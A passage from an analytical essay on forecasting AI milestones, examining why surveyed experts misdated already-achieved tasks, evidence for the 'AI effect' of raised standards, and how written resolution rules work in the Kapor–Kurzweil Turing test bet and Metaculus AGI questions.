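The conditions of the survey made such answers more likely. AI Impacts told respondents in the questionnaire that it would take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses", so they were not expected to check how well computers already played poker.

A constant distance need not be careless, though, if the task really is undone. Suppose a researcher thinks that each year brings a 13% chance of a robot that folds laundry well enough. The chance of still having no such robot after five years is

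0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

so the researcher's 50% date is five years away. If six years pass without success and the researcher still thinks that 13% a year is right, the 50% date is again five years away. The forecast has slipped by six years although the researcher has been perfectly consistent. Slipping dates for laundry or for running races are therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting. The same reasoning can't excuse a forecast for something that has already happened, which is why the finished tasks are worth so much more as evidence than their small number suggests.

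### Missed news, or a misleading list?

Poker's forecast date slipped by eight years, the most of any of the 32 tasks, even though Pluribus was not obscure. Its makers published it in *Science*, and *Scientific American* announced that AI had conquered "poker's final milestone". Some respondents still may not have heard of it, since they were drawn from authors at two very large machine-learning conferences, and someone who works on medical images may well pay no attention to card games. A researcher who had never heard of Pluribus would have had good reason to move the date, because the 2016 respondents had said 2019 and, as far as this researcher knew, that year had passed without an AI winning.

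It is much less plausible that the experts had missed the news about the Python task. GitHub offered a preview of Copilot, an assistant that writes code, in June 2021 and put it on general sale while the 2022 survey was open. Most machine-learning researchers write Python, and it is hard to imagine that many of them had not heard of Copilot. They still estimated that AI was three years away from writing simple sorting code.

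Comparing specialists with everyone else would be the obvious check. AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and it has published the anonymised answers. But each of the 738 respondents in 2022 forecast four tasks, so only about 90 people forecast any one task, and few of them are likely to have worked on games. Some of the best-informed people may not have been in the sample. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team draws its names. The same may have been true, to a smaller extent, in 2022.

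The list may have misled respondents, because asking when machines will win at poker implies that they haven't yet. A respondent who remembered Pluribus might have concluded that the question meant something harder. Alexander considers whether poker was in effect a trick question, and answers with what he calls a control group, the tasks that ChatGPT was about to do. The public had not seen a machine do these tasks the way ChatGPT soon would, so respondents had no reason to doubt their memory. If the trick had caused the errors, the forecasts for these tasks should have been much better.

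Respondents placed the three finished tasks three to five years away, and the four clear ChatGPT tasks between four and a half and ten. Similarly, respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey gave machines a 50% chance of winning at Atari games by 2024, but DeepMind announced Agent57 five or six months after the survey, in March 2020. Whether Agent57 met the milestone is disputed, though Zhang and colleagues thought it did. Respondents could not have been confused by this success, because it had not happened when they answered.

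So experts made errors of several years even without a trick question, but the list may still have affected the poker forecast. The ChatGPT tasks show how badly respondents foresaw the next few months, while poker required them only to remember, and these two failings can produce errors of similar size. The control also can't test a weaker version of the assumption. If respondents took a task's presence on the list to mean that it was at least a few years off, they would have been wrong about poker and ChatGPT for the same reason. AI Impacts could test whether the list caused the poker error by telling a random half of its respondents that machines may already have done some of the tasks. If the poker forecast then dropped to zero years in that half only, the list was the cause.

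The 2023 survey gives a limited test of whether experts had missed the news. Practically every AI researcher must have known about ChatGPT by October 2023, and the forecast dates moved earlier, but only by a year on average. Since fourteen months had passed, the average task was a little over two years closer than it had been in 2022. The respondents had changed, because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the old and new venues held similar opinions. News does seem to have moved the forecasts, though the average over all 32 tasks is a rough measure of its effect because it includes tasks ChatGPT didn't help with, such as those involving laundry and LEGO.

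### Strict readings and raised standards

A strict reader could deny that the poker task was finished. The task was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, whose main event is a tournament with thousands of entrants. Pluribus played at tables of six, and every player started each hand with the same number of chips, so it never had to manage a shrinking stack over several days. Stein-Perlman's objection about training data is a similarly strict reading of the Python task.

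A strict reading explains why some careful people might give a finished task a future date, but it doesn't explain as well why that date was so many years away. A lab that had built Pluribus could surely have adapted it to tournament play within a year, which is all "feasible" requires. A strict reading also can't explain by itself why the answers changed, since the wording was practically the same in 2016, when the median respondent thought the task was three years away. It also explains little about the four ChatGPT tasks, whose wording is mostly loose. For example, an explanation of game moves only has to satisfy a layman.

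If experts had raised the standard because a machine had met the old one, they would have read "well enough to win" more strictly in 2022 than in 2016. The forecasts for finished tasks should then have slipped further than the rest. The poker forecast fits this pattern, since it slipped by eight years. The forecast for sorting unfamiliar objects slipped by four and a half years, which is about normal for a task that had seemed close in 2016. The forecast for Python, where the success was most familiar to the respondents, moved earlier by one year.

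Some forecasts moved years later even though no machine had done the task. The date for learning Go from no more games than a human champion has played moved by seven and a half years, the five-kilometre race by six, and folding laundry by five and a half. Success at the task can't explain these changes, and whatever caused them could also have moved the poker date. Three finished tasks are too few to rule out that experts raised the standard somewhat, particularly for poker. But the survey results can be explained without a raised standard, so the 2027 poker forecast doesn't prove the AI effect.

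Rough guessing is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the round numbers, the errors over ChatGPT, and the placing of finished tasks about as far in the future as unfinished ones. Some experts probably also missed the news about poker, which added to the error there, and a strict reading of the Python task probably added to the error on that one. This explanation is compatible with Grace's view that the survey's forecasts should be treated as rough estimates, which matter more as a reason for closer study than for their exact numbers.

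The surveys can't take the question much further, because they record the year a respondent chose but not the performance the respondent had in mind. If two people both write "five years" for poker, one may be picturing a win at a table of six and the other a win in a tournament of thousands. AI Impacts could find out with a method it already uses to test new questions, in which people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. A few dozen such interviews about finished tasks would show who had never heard of Pluribus, who had heard of it but didn't think it counted, and who would have counted it in 2016.

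### The same people, three years apart

Another weakness of most of these comparisons is that the respondents were different each time, so a date can move because people changed their minds or because other people answered. The exception is the 49 people who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, whose 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues found them by writing to all 352 original respondents, 84 of whom replied.

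The group's date slipped by 14 years in little more than three, a slip rate of about 4. If the group had kept forecasting HLMI the same number of years away, the date would have moved only to about 2065. On its face, the result suggests that researchers who had watched three years of rapid progress came to think HLMI was further off. They may have raised their idea of what "every task" demands, but they could equally have become more pessimistic about the technology while reading the definition as before.

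The evidence for either interpretation is weak, because the change was not statistically significant. Individual forecasts for HLMI differ by many decades, so in a group of 49, a few people answering differently on another day can shift the combined date by years. Also, only 14% of the 49 people who answered the second survey had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of the 303 who did not answer. Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI considerably sooner, so even a real change among the 49 might not have held for the other 303.

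The matched group is even less useful for finished tasks. Only 41 people gave usable forecasts for the narrower milestones in both years, and each forecast about three, which leaves roughly four people per task. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant link between a person's forecasts for HLMI and for the milestones in their main sample, so the 14-year shift can't substitute for the missing task results.

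In 2022 AI Impacts tried the design again, contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and giving them the questions they had seen before instead of a new random selection. This is the right way to learn whether a researcher who expected a poker win by 2019 later accepted that it had happened. But by Alexander's count, only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before. Each was asked about four tasks, so only five or six of them would have been asked about poker.

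## Whether people raise the standard when machines meet it

Polls and psychology experiments have come closer than the AI Impacts surveys to measuring the AI effect, though mostly among the general public and students. The polls provide evidence about relabelling, and the experiments about how people's criteria change. Neither supports the AI effect as strongly as its fame suggests.

### Which products people call AI

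In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who later worked on the 2019 survey of AI researchers, asked 2,000 American adults about ten technologies that use AI or machine learning. They published the results in *General attitudes toward AI*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). About a quarter of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked "which of the following technologies, if any, uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" and could select any number. The others were asked about "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" instead. Zhang and Dafoe deliberately left all four terms undefined. The full questionnaire, in GovAI's *Appendix B*, includes the percentages for each term.

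| Technology | Uses AI | Uses automation | Uses machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% |

Only 29% of respondents thought that Google Translate used AI. Zhang and Dafoe suggested three possible reasons: respondents weren't paying attention, they didn't know how the products worked, or they had stopped thinking of familiar products as AI.

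Inattention lowered the figures. In the group that saw the word "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots, so nearly a third missed an item with "robots" in its name. GovAI's *Appendix C* also shows that people who spent an unusually short or long time on the survey ticked fewer items. But Zhang and Dafoe shuffled the order of the items, so an inattentive person was as likely to skip virtual assistants as Google Translate. Inattention therefore can't explain why 63% ticked virtual assistants and only 29% ticked Google Translate.

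Familiarity doesn't explain the gap well either. Siri was on millions of phones in 2018, and most respondents still called virtual assistants AI, while fewer said the same of industrial robots, which most people never see. The technologies most often called AI mostly talk, move about or do something a person visibly used to do. YouGov later asked Americans what they think of first when they think of AI, and more chose robotic automation systems (20%) than tools that generate text (13%). Someone who pictures AI as a robot may never have considered a translation website to be AI, rather than having stopped considering it AI.

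The best sign of relabelling in the 2018 results is that people called Google Search and online recommendations "machine learning" about ten percentage points more often than "AI". Machine learning is a branch of AI, so anyone who understood both terms should have ticked both. But many respondents probably didn't know the technical meaning and took "machine learning" literally, as a machine that learns, which fits a site that works out which films you like.

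A more recent poll found a similar gap between use and recognition. In late 2024 Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, and 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. Yet 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled, including navigation apps, streaming services and weather apps. So at least 49% had used one of these products but said they hadn't used AI.

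Some of them may have been justified, because weather forecasts in 2024 still came mainly from simulations of the atmosphere, with AI in a supporting role at most. Gallup also defined AI as systems that do tasks which "normally require human intelligence". Because of the word "normally", a task can stop counting as AI once machines routinely do it, which is the AI effect. Planning a route across an unfamiliar city normally required human intelligence in 1990, but phones now plan most routes, so a respondent could reasonably say that it no longer does.

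YouGov's *AI Uses* reports that 31% of Americans say they have used AI to translate text, while 24% say they haven't and wouldn't consider it. Some of the 24% have probably used Google Translate. YouGov could check by asking a random half of its sample whether they have used "AI" to translate text and the other half whether they have used "a website or app" to do so. The difference would show how many people use translation tools without calling them AI.

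These polls show that many people don't call everyday software AI. They may have stopped calling it AI once it became routine, but they may also never have thought about it. To show that people had changed their minds, a pollster would have to ask about the same product when it was new and again when it was routine.

### What people call essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known experiments on whether news of AI changes people's criteria. They called their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the tendency that Tesler and McCorduck described. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) explains the design. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They thought the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs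 and feeling love, were distinctive to humans. They checked this division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each.

About 800 other people then read a randomly chosen article, about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Santoro and Monin found the same in later experiments, including one in which they merely told people that AI was improving. The whole series had 5,111 participants.

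The shared attributes matter more for milestones, and their ratings didn't fall. Santoro and Monin expected people to say that logic mattered less once machines were good at it, as Tesler's remark implies, but people didn't. In their summary, Santoro and Monin compare the finding to pocket calculators making mental algebra irrelevant as a sign of true intelligence. The comparison fits their data poorly because logic, unlike algebra, kept its status.

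The change in these experiments could also be small. With about 400 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is 0.3 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. Repeated experiments make it likely that the change is real, but a change of this size would hardly turn a success into a failure.

Participants also gave their ratings just after reading, in the months before ChatGPT, and Santoro and Monin say they don't know whether people who use such tools every day would react the same way. They also didn't ask anyone to judge a machine's performance. Someone can come to see humour as more central to being human and still agree that a machine plays poker well enough to win. This change of view could affect which milestones people choose next, since a survey team that has come to value humour may ask when machines will be funny,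 but it gives no reason to expect people to judge the old milestones more strictly.

### Blue dots and rare failures

Experiments unrelated to AI give better evidence that a standard can move without anyone noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue end of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to identify dots as blue that they had earlier said were not. The other half, for whom the share stayed the same, didn't change their judgments.

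Warning a new group that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this shift. In another version, Levari and colleagues told some people to judge consistently and offered a further group a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. The instruction alone didn't help, but the group offered the bonus shifted about 30% less than people given no special instructions, according to the statistical model's main estimate. The shift also occurred among 48 people judging whether faces were threatening, and among others judging whether proposed scientific studies were ethical. When blue dots became more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

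For AI, the category could be "the machine still can't do this properly". As machines improve and clear failures become rare, a judge may start counting small flaws as failures. A translation with one clumsy idiom would have looked excellent when most machine translations were barely readable, but it may now look like proof that machines can't translate. The experiment with more blue dots also suggests that people may become choosier about what they call a success as successes become common.

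The comparison with expert surveys is limited. Levari's student participants made hundreds of quick judgements in one sitting, so each dot could affect how they saw the next. An expert in an AI survey judges a given task once, and the next survey usually goes to different people. The students also changed their minds mainly about dots in the middle of the range and kept agreeing about very blue and very purple ones. A similar mechanism could therefore affect judgements of a noisy transcription, but it couldn't make a laundry robot that folds twice as fast and neatly as a shop employee look like a failure. Levari and colleagues note that there is no objectively correct answer to whether an ambiguous dot is blue, but there is one to whether the robot beat the employee.

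Even the direction of the effect depends on the situation. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on searching for rare things has found the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare. Someone checking thousands of mostly good machine translations for an occasional serious error may grow careless and pass the bad ones, in effect lowering the standard.

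### Experiments with art, and a survey of researchers

Since image generators became popular, most research of this kind has used art. *Moving the Goal Posts* comes closest to showing what happens after people see a machine succeed. In its online experiment, some participants rated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one, while others rated only human-made sculptures. Those who had seen the AI's work gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human's. The researchers also found that Reddit's art forums and reviews on the art website Artnet shifted towards such criteria after ChatGPT was released.

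The experiment is stronger evidence than the online discussions. ChatGPT's release is an odd dividing line for opinions about art, because ChatGPT at first produced only text and popular image generators had come out some months earlier. But the experiment's participants were judging human work. Their criteria changed, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have withdrawn credit from a machine that had already earned it.

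Other studies have found that people hold machines to a stricter standard, but they may have done so from the start. In the *Defending humankind* (2023) experiments, people liked the same artwork less and found it less creative when it was labelled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. In *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity*, people rated products labelled as AI-made as less creative only if the products were very useful, and the bias was strongest among those who felt threatened by AI. Such a bias could make a judge refuse to count a machine's song as good enough for the charts. But hiding the label would remove the bias, and a bias of constant size can't explain why a forecast date moves later.

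Seeing a machine succeed can also make people less protective of human uniqueness. The developmental psychologist pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, describes an experiment that Jacobs and colleagues published in 2024. After exposure to ChatGPT, participants questioned whether the human mind was unique in its abilities, and even in its capacity to feel. If everyone responded to AI by defending human uniqueness, participants should have become more convinced of it.

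All these participants were members of the public or students. The nearest evidence on AI researchers is a survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers from fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience chose which criteria mattered to their idea of intelligence and which were missing from current systems based on language models. 29% agreed that those systems were intelligent.

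| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Embodiment (being in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

Only 23% of researchers chose embodiment, which should have been popular if they chose their criteria to keep machines out, because a language model has no body. Problem solving was important to 74%, although fewer than a third thought it was lacking. The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2 across all ten criteria in the analysis, but rises to about 0.5 without embodiment. The pattern therefore depends heavily on one criterion, and ten criteria are too few to settle the matter.

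The age of the criteria is better evidence. Højer and colleagues based their list on 72 definitions of intelligence that other researchers had collected by 2007. Those definitions stressed the ability to adapt to new situations, so a researcher who says a language model isn't intelligent because it adapts badly is using a standard much older than the model. But respondents chose from a list made largely of older ideas, so the survey could easily miss new criteria that people had invented to exclude language models.

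Many people gave up on the survey after the opening questions about themselves, just before they had to say what intelligence was. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find that question hard. If so, some experts had no definite standard to raise and formed one when they had to answer a questionnaire.

### When a new standard is justified

A change of criterion right after a machine meets it is to be expected if people are learning from the result, because the evidence that a test measures less than people thought often comes from the first machine to pass it. People who complain about moving goalposts often assume that the original criterion was right. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives as an example the public's calm when GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. But the exam was designed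 for people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who has studied enough law to pass can usually also work out which parts of a client's rambling story matter. A machine might pass without being able to do this, and nobody could have found that out before a machine passed.

The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, calls such achievements "false summits". A climber who reaches what looked like the top and sees more mountain ahead hasn't moved the summit. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that OpenAI's o3 model was not AGI, gives a more testable version of the idea. On this view, a skill is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself, so a system may have a skill because its programmers supplied the solution. A system that solves a task but fails on a modified version has improved its performance without becoming more intelligent.

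This argument is right about many tests, but critics can also use it to dismiss any success. A critic can always modify a task until the machine fails, but most people would fail too if it were modified enough. The critic should therefore give the modified task to people who passed the original. Suppose 90% of the people who pass a law exam can also advise a client with an unusual problem, but only 30% of the machines that pass can do so. The exam is then weaker evidence about machines than about people. If 90% of the machines can also advise the client, a critic who still rejects the exam needs another reason.

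An experiment could more directly separate learning from moving the standard. Researchers would randomly divide AI experts into three groups and ask each group how accurate a machine must be to transcribe speech as well as a typical person. Before answering, the first group would receive no news, the second would read that a machine had just reached 95% accuracy, and the third would read the same report and also learn that the machine did much worse on unfamiliar accents. A higher threshold in the second group than in the first would show that success alone had raised the standard. If only the third group set a higher threshold, the experts would be responding to evidence about the machine's weaknesses. The third group might also ask for a test with more accents. That would be a sensible new milestone, but it wouldn't justify forecasting a later date for the old one.

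### How much of the misdating this could explain

These findings could explain only a little of why the experts misdated tasks that machines had already done. Relabelling is an unlikely cause, because the survey described what machines had to do, and a machine-learning researcher would almost certainly recognise a program like Copilot as AI. Santoro and Monin's participants didn't think less of the abilities that machines had acquired. The effect that Levari and colleagues found could matter for a borderline case, such as whether winning at a table of six counts as winning a poker tournament, but much less for simple Python code.

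The forecast dates suggest that any raised standard had little effect. Of the three finished tasks, only poker slipped further than was typical for tasks that had seemed about as close in 2016. It slipped three years further, probably in part because some experts had never heard of Pluribus. A raised standard may have added a year or two, but with so few respondents per task, the whole three-year difference could be due to chance.

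## Written resolution rules in bets and on forecasting platforms

If people can raise a standard without noticing, one remedy is to define every term of a milestone question in advance, so that whoever resolves it has little to interpret. Kurzweil had reason to want this, since he complained in an old interview, quoted in TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, that whenever researchers master an area of AI, "it ceases to be considered AI". In 2002 he bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that define even the word "human". Forecasting platforms, websites where anyone can enter a forecast and have it scored, later tried something similar with lists of exams and games.

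Written resolution rules prevent some arguments, but they also tie a question to particular tests, which can change or fall out of use over ten or twenty years.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kurzweil's opponent is Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. Kapor and Kurzweil staked $20,000 in *Bet 1* (2002), which the Long Now Foundation administers. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test "by 2029", which could exclude 2029, but the detailed rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) give Kurzweil until the end of that year.

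The rules define a human as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. This is a better human baseline than the undated "human workers" of the AI Impacts surveys, because neither the judges nor the people competing with the computer may consult a chatbot. But the judges of 2029 will still be more experienced than those of 2001, since they will have read chatbots' prose for years and may recognise it. The definition of a computer is much looser and covers any nonbiological hardware and software, including a program built only to win.

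In each trial, three judges exchange text messages with the computer and with three people, called foils. Each judge spends two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. The ranking protects Kapor against judges who label every candidate human, because they must still rank the candidates against each other.

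A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. This matters because even a perfect imitator could fail a trial by chance. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the humans, so they rank the candidates at random, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer's median rank then falls in the upper half with probability 1/2, and ties, which count in its favour, add another 1/16, so its chance of passing one trial is 9/16, or 56%.

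| Trials the computer must pass | Calculation | Chance for a perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 1 − (7/16)³ | 92% |
| At least two of three | 3 × (9/16)² × (7/16) + (9/16)³ | 59% |
| All three | (9/16)³ | 18% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person might thus be almost certain to win the session or very likely to lose it, depending on a number that Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify.

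A committee of three will have to supply the number. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they nominate, hold two of the seats, and together they choose a third member with a middle-ground view. The committee also uses its "best judgment" to appoint the judges, which may be its most important decision. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a study in which people held short text conversations with a person and a machine, then said which one they thought was human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which the researchers had prompted to play a person, 56% of the time. They also picked ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, 23% of the time, which suggests they were not very demanding judges. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that fooling ordinary people is not the same as fooling a trained judge, and the rules of the bet allow the committee to appoint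 either kind.

Written resolution rules exclude the common argument over whether a machine that passes a test is intelligent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts the people who disagree about language models and the Turing test into those who think the models have passed and show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and those who think they haven't passed. Only the disagreement over whether they have passed matters for Kurzweil's bet, because he wins if a computer passes, whatever anyone concludes about its mind.

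Kapor and Kurzweil also made the rules hard to change. While both are available, they must both agree to any amendment, and they can amend a rule only if it is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. If a machine seemed to have won by a trick, Kapor could appeal to Turing's intent and ask for a harder test, but he would need the consent of Kurzweil, whose chances of winning the bet would fall.

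As of December 2026, the bet is open. Kurzweil could have claimed victory in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in five-minute conversations and its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still expects a machine to pass by 2029.

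Forecasters mostly agree with him. In September 2025 Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test in the bet. Two months earlier, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had put his chance of winning at 60%. That market resolves to "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. Someone who is confident about the technology but doubts that the foundation will organise the trials and publish a verdict should give a lower figure there, as Ana did with the strict judge of news summaries. The two sites also have different users, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

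Kapor and Kurzweil anticipated that nobody might bother to run the test, so their rules provide for a final session in 2029. Anyone who wants an earlier session has to raise the money for it. The bet can therefore establish whether a machine can pass by the deadline, but probably not when one first could.

### Metaculus's two questions on general AI

Metaculus is a forecasting platform whose users earn points for accuracy. Its best-known questions on AI ask when a single system will pass several tests. The Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* originally defined AGI by four tasks, which it described as easy for a typical college-educated person.

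| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize |
| Ambiguous sentences | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams |
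| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam problem or report its progress in the game. This clause stops a company from bundling four specialised programs and calling them one. The question resolves on either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. Anthony (2020) opened the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020, and it can stay open until 2200, when he will no longer be alive to choose the experts.

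A copy from Our World in Data (2023) shows that by March 2023 the question's title had changed from artificial general intelligence to "weakly general AI". The tests stayed the same, so the new title did not harm the forecasts and probably described them more fairly. Lowering the title while language models were improving looks like the AI effect, but the original text already included the caveat that its definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question about machines matching humans.

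Metaculus's harder question is about "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". Its first requirement, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which the judges actively try to identify the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a model car, which Alexander describes as a Lego set.

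Metaculus still had both questions open in late July 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the easier question and 8 November 2030 for the harder one. Nine months earlier the medians had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033. The harder question's date had moved more than two and a half years closer, and the easier one's only six weeks. If both dates depended mainly on how capable AI was, the easier question's date should have moved more. It seems to depend mainly on something else.

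Users disagree about which of the question's four tests is the main obstacle to resolving it. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three tests as met in February 2026, leaving only the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*: GPT-3 had passed the sentence test, GPT-4 the exam and GPT-4.5 the conversation. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* also identifies the game as the obstacle, and considers the question resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 came out. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) identifies the conversation as the hardest test, because it is the only one with an opponent who can change tactics.

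A strict judge could reject much of Mollick's count. He names three systems, but the question requires a single system. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd sentences and no higher than 78% on a larger, harder set. GPT-4's training data very probably included more than ten SAT exams. These objections show only that nobody has met the conditions as Anthony wrote them, and they give no reason to doubt that the models of late 2026 could do the first three tasks.

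A company can't resolve the Metaculus question just by announcing AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Under Metaculus's rules, such a remark doesn't count unless the developers also state that the system can pass the four tests.

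### Why the slowest test sets the date

An invented question shows what happens when one system must pass four tests. Suppose that the dates turn out as follows.

| Test | One system could pass it from | Somebody shows that system passing in |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 2024 | 2027 |
| Programming problems | 2025 | 2027 |
| Two-hour conversation | 2027 | 2028 |
| An old video game | 2026 | 2033 |

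The question resolves in 2033, because the date of a joint milestone is the latest of its parts:

*D* = max(*D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃, *D*₄)

A system able to do all four tasks existed in 2027, but the question stayed open for another six years only because the laboratories had little interest in one of the tasks, an old video game. Without the game, the question would have resolved in 2028. Making the system twice as good at exams would not have changed when the question resolved.

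The same thing happens to the probabilities. Say that a forecaster gives the four tests a 95%, 95%, 90% and 40% chance of being passed by a certain year. If the results are independent, the chance that the system passes all of them is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 0.32

If the results of the four tests are correlated, the chance of passing all of them could be as high as 40%, but no higher, because that is the chance of passing the slowest test alone. Even if the other three were certain to be passed, the chance would be only eight percentage points above the 32%.

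Metaculus's questions on individual tests give some idea of which requirements delay the joint forecasts. In 2025, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median forecast of spring 2029, about four years before the median for the harder question on general AI. Forecasters must have expected another requirement to take longer, most likely assembling the model car, which needs a robot.

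The evidence on the game is less clear. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asked when an AI would learn the game in under 30 minutes, and at one point its median was April 2026. That is well before the date for the joint question, even though the joint question allows 100 hours. The two medians are not closely comparable, though, because only 62 people had forecast the 30-minute version, and a program that only plays Atari games could meet it, while the joint question needs a player that can also hold a conversation.

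### How exact rules fail

The Loebner Prize, on which Metaculus modelled its conversation test, last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September 2021 with forecasts centred on 2031. With the prize no longer running, the question had no sensible answer, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" the following month. The easier question on general AI avoided this problem because it asks for a test "of the type" that would have won the silver medal. A judge now has to decide what type that was, and no program ever won the medal to serve as an example.

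Other tests remain in use, but machines pass them without the ability the tests were meant to measure. The chatbot Eugene Goostman had the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges made allowances for its poor English and ignorance. Those lower expectations let it meet the threshold its promoters had chosen, which was to convince 30% of judges that it was human after five minutes of conversation.

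ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a harder case. In April 2026 Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1%. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. These results show real skill at learning new games, but the foundation that runs the test says a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out most of what makes the real world difficult. That is a fair point, though it would be easier to accept if the foundation had not presented the test as an alarm for AGI.

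The 99.9% score also depended on OpenAI's supporting software, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. Live Science reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software. A question about when an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 that didn't specify the software would therefore have had two defensible answers within five months of the test's release.

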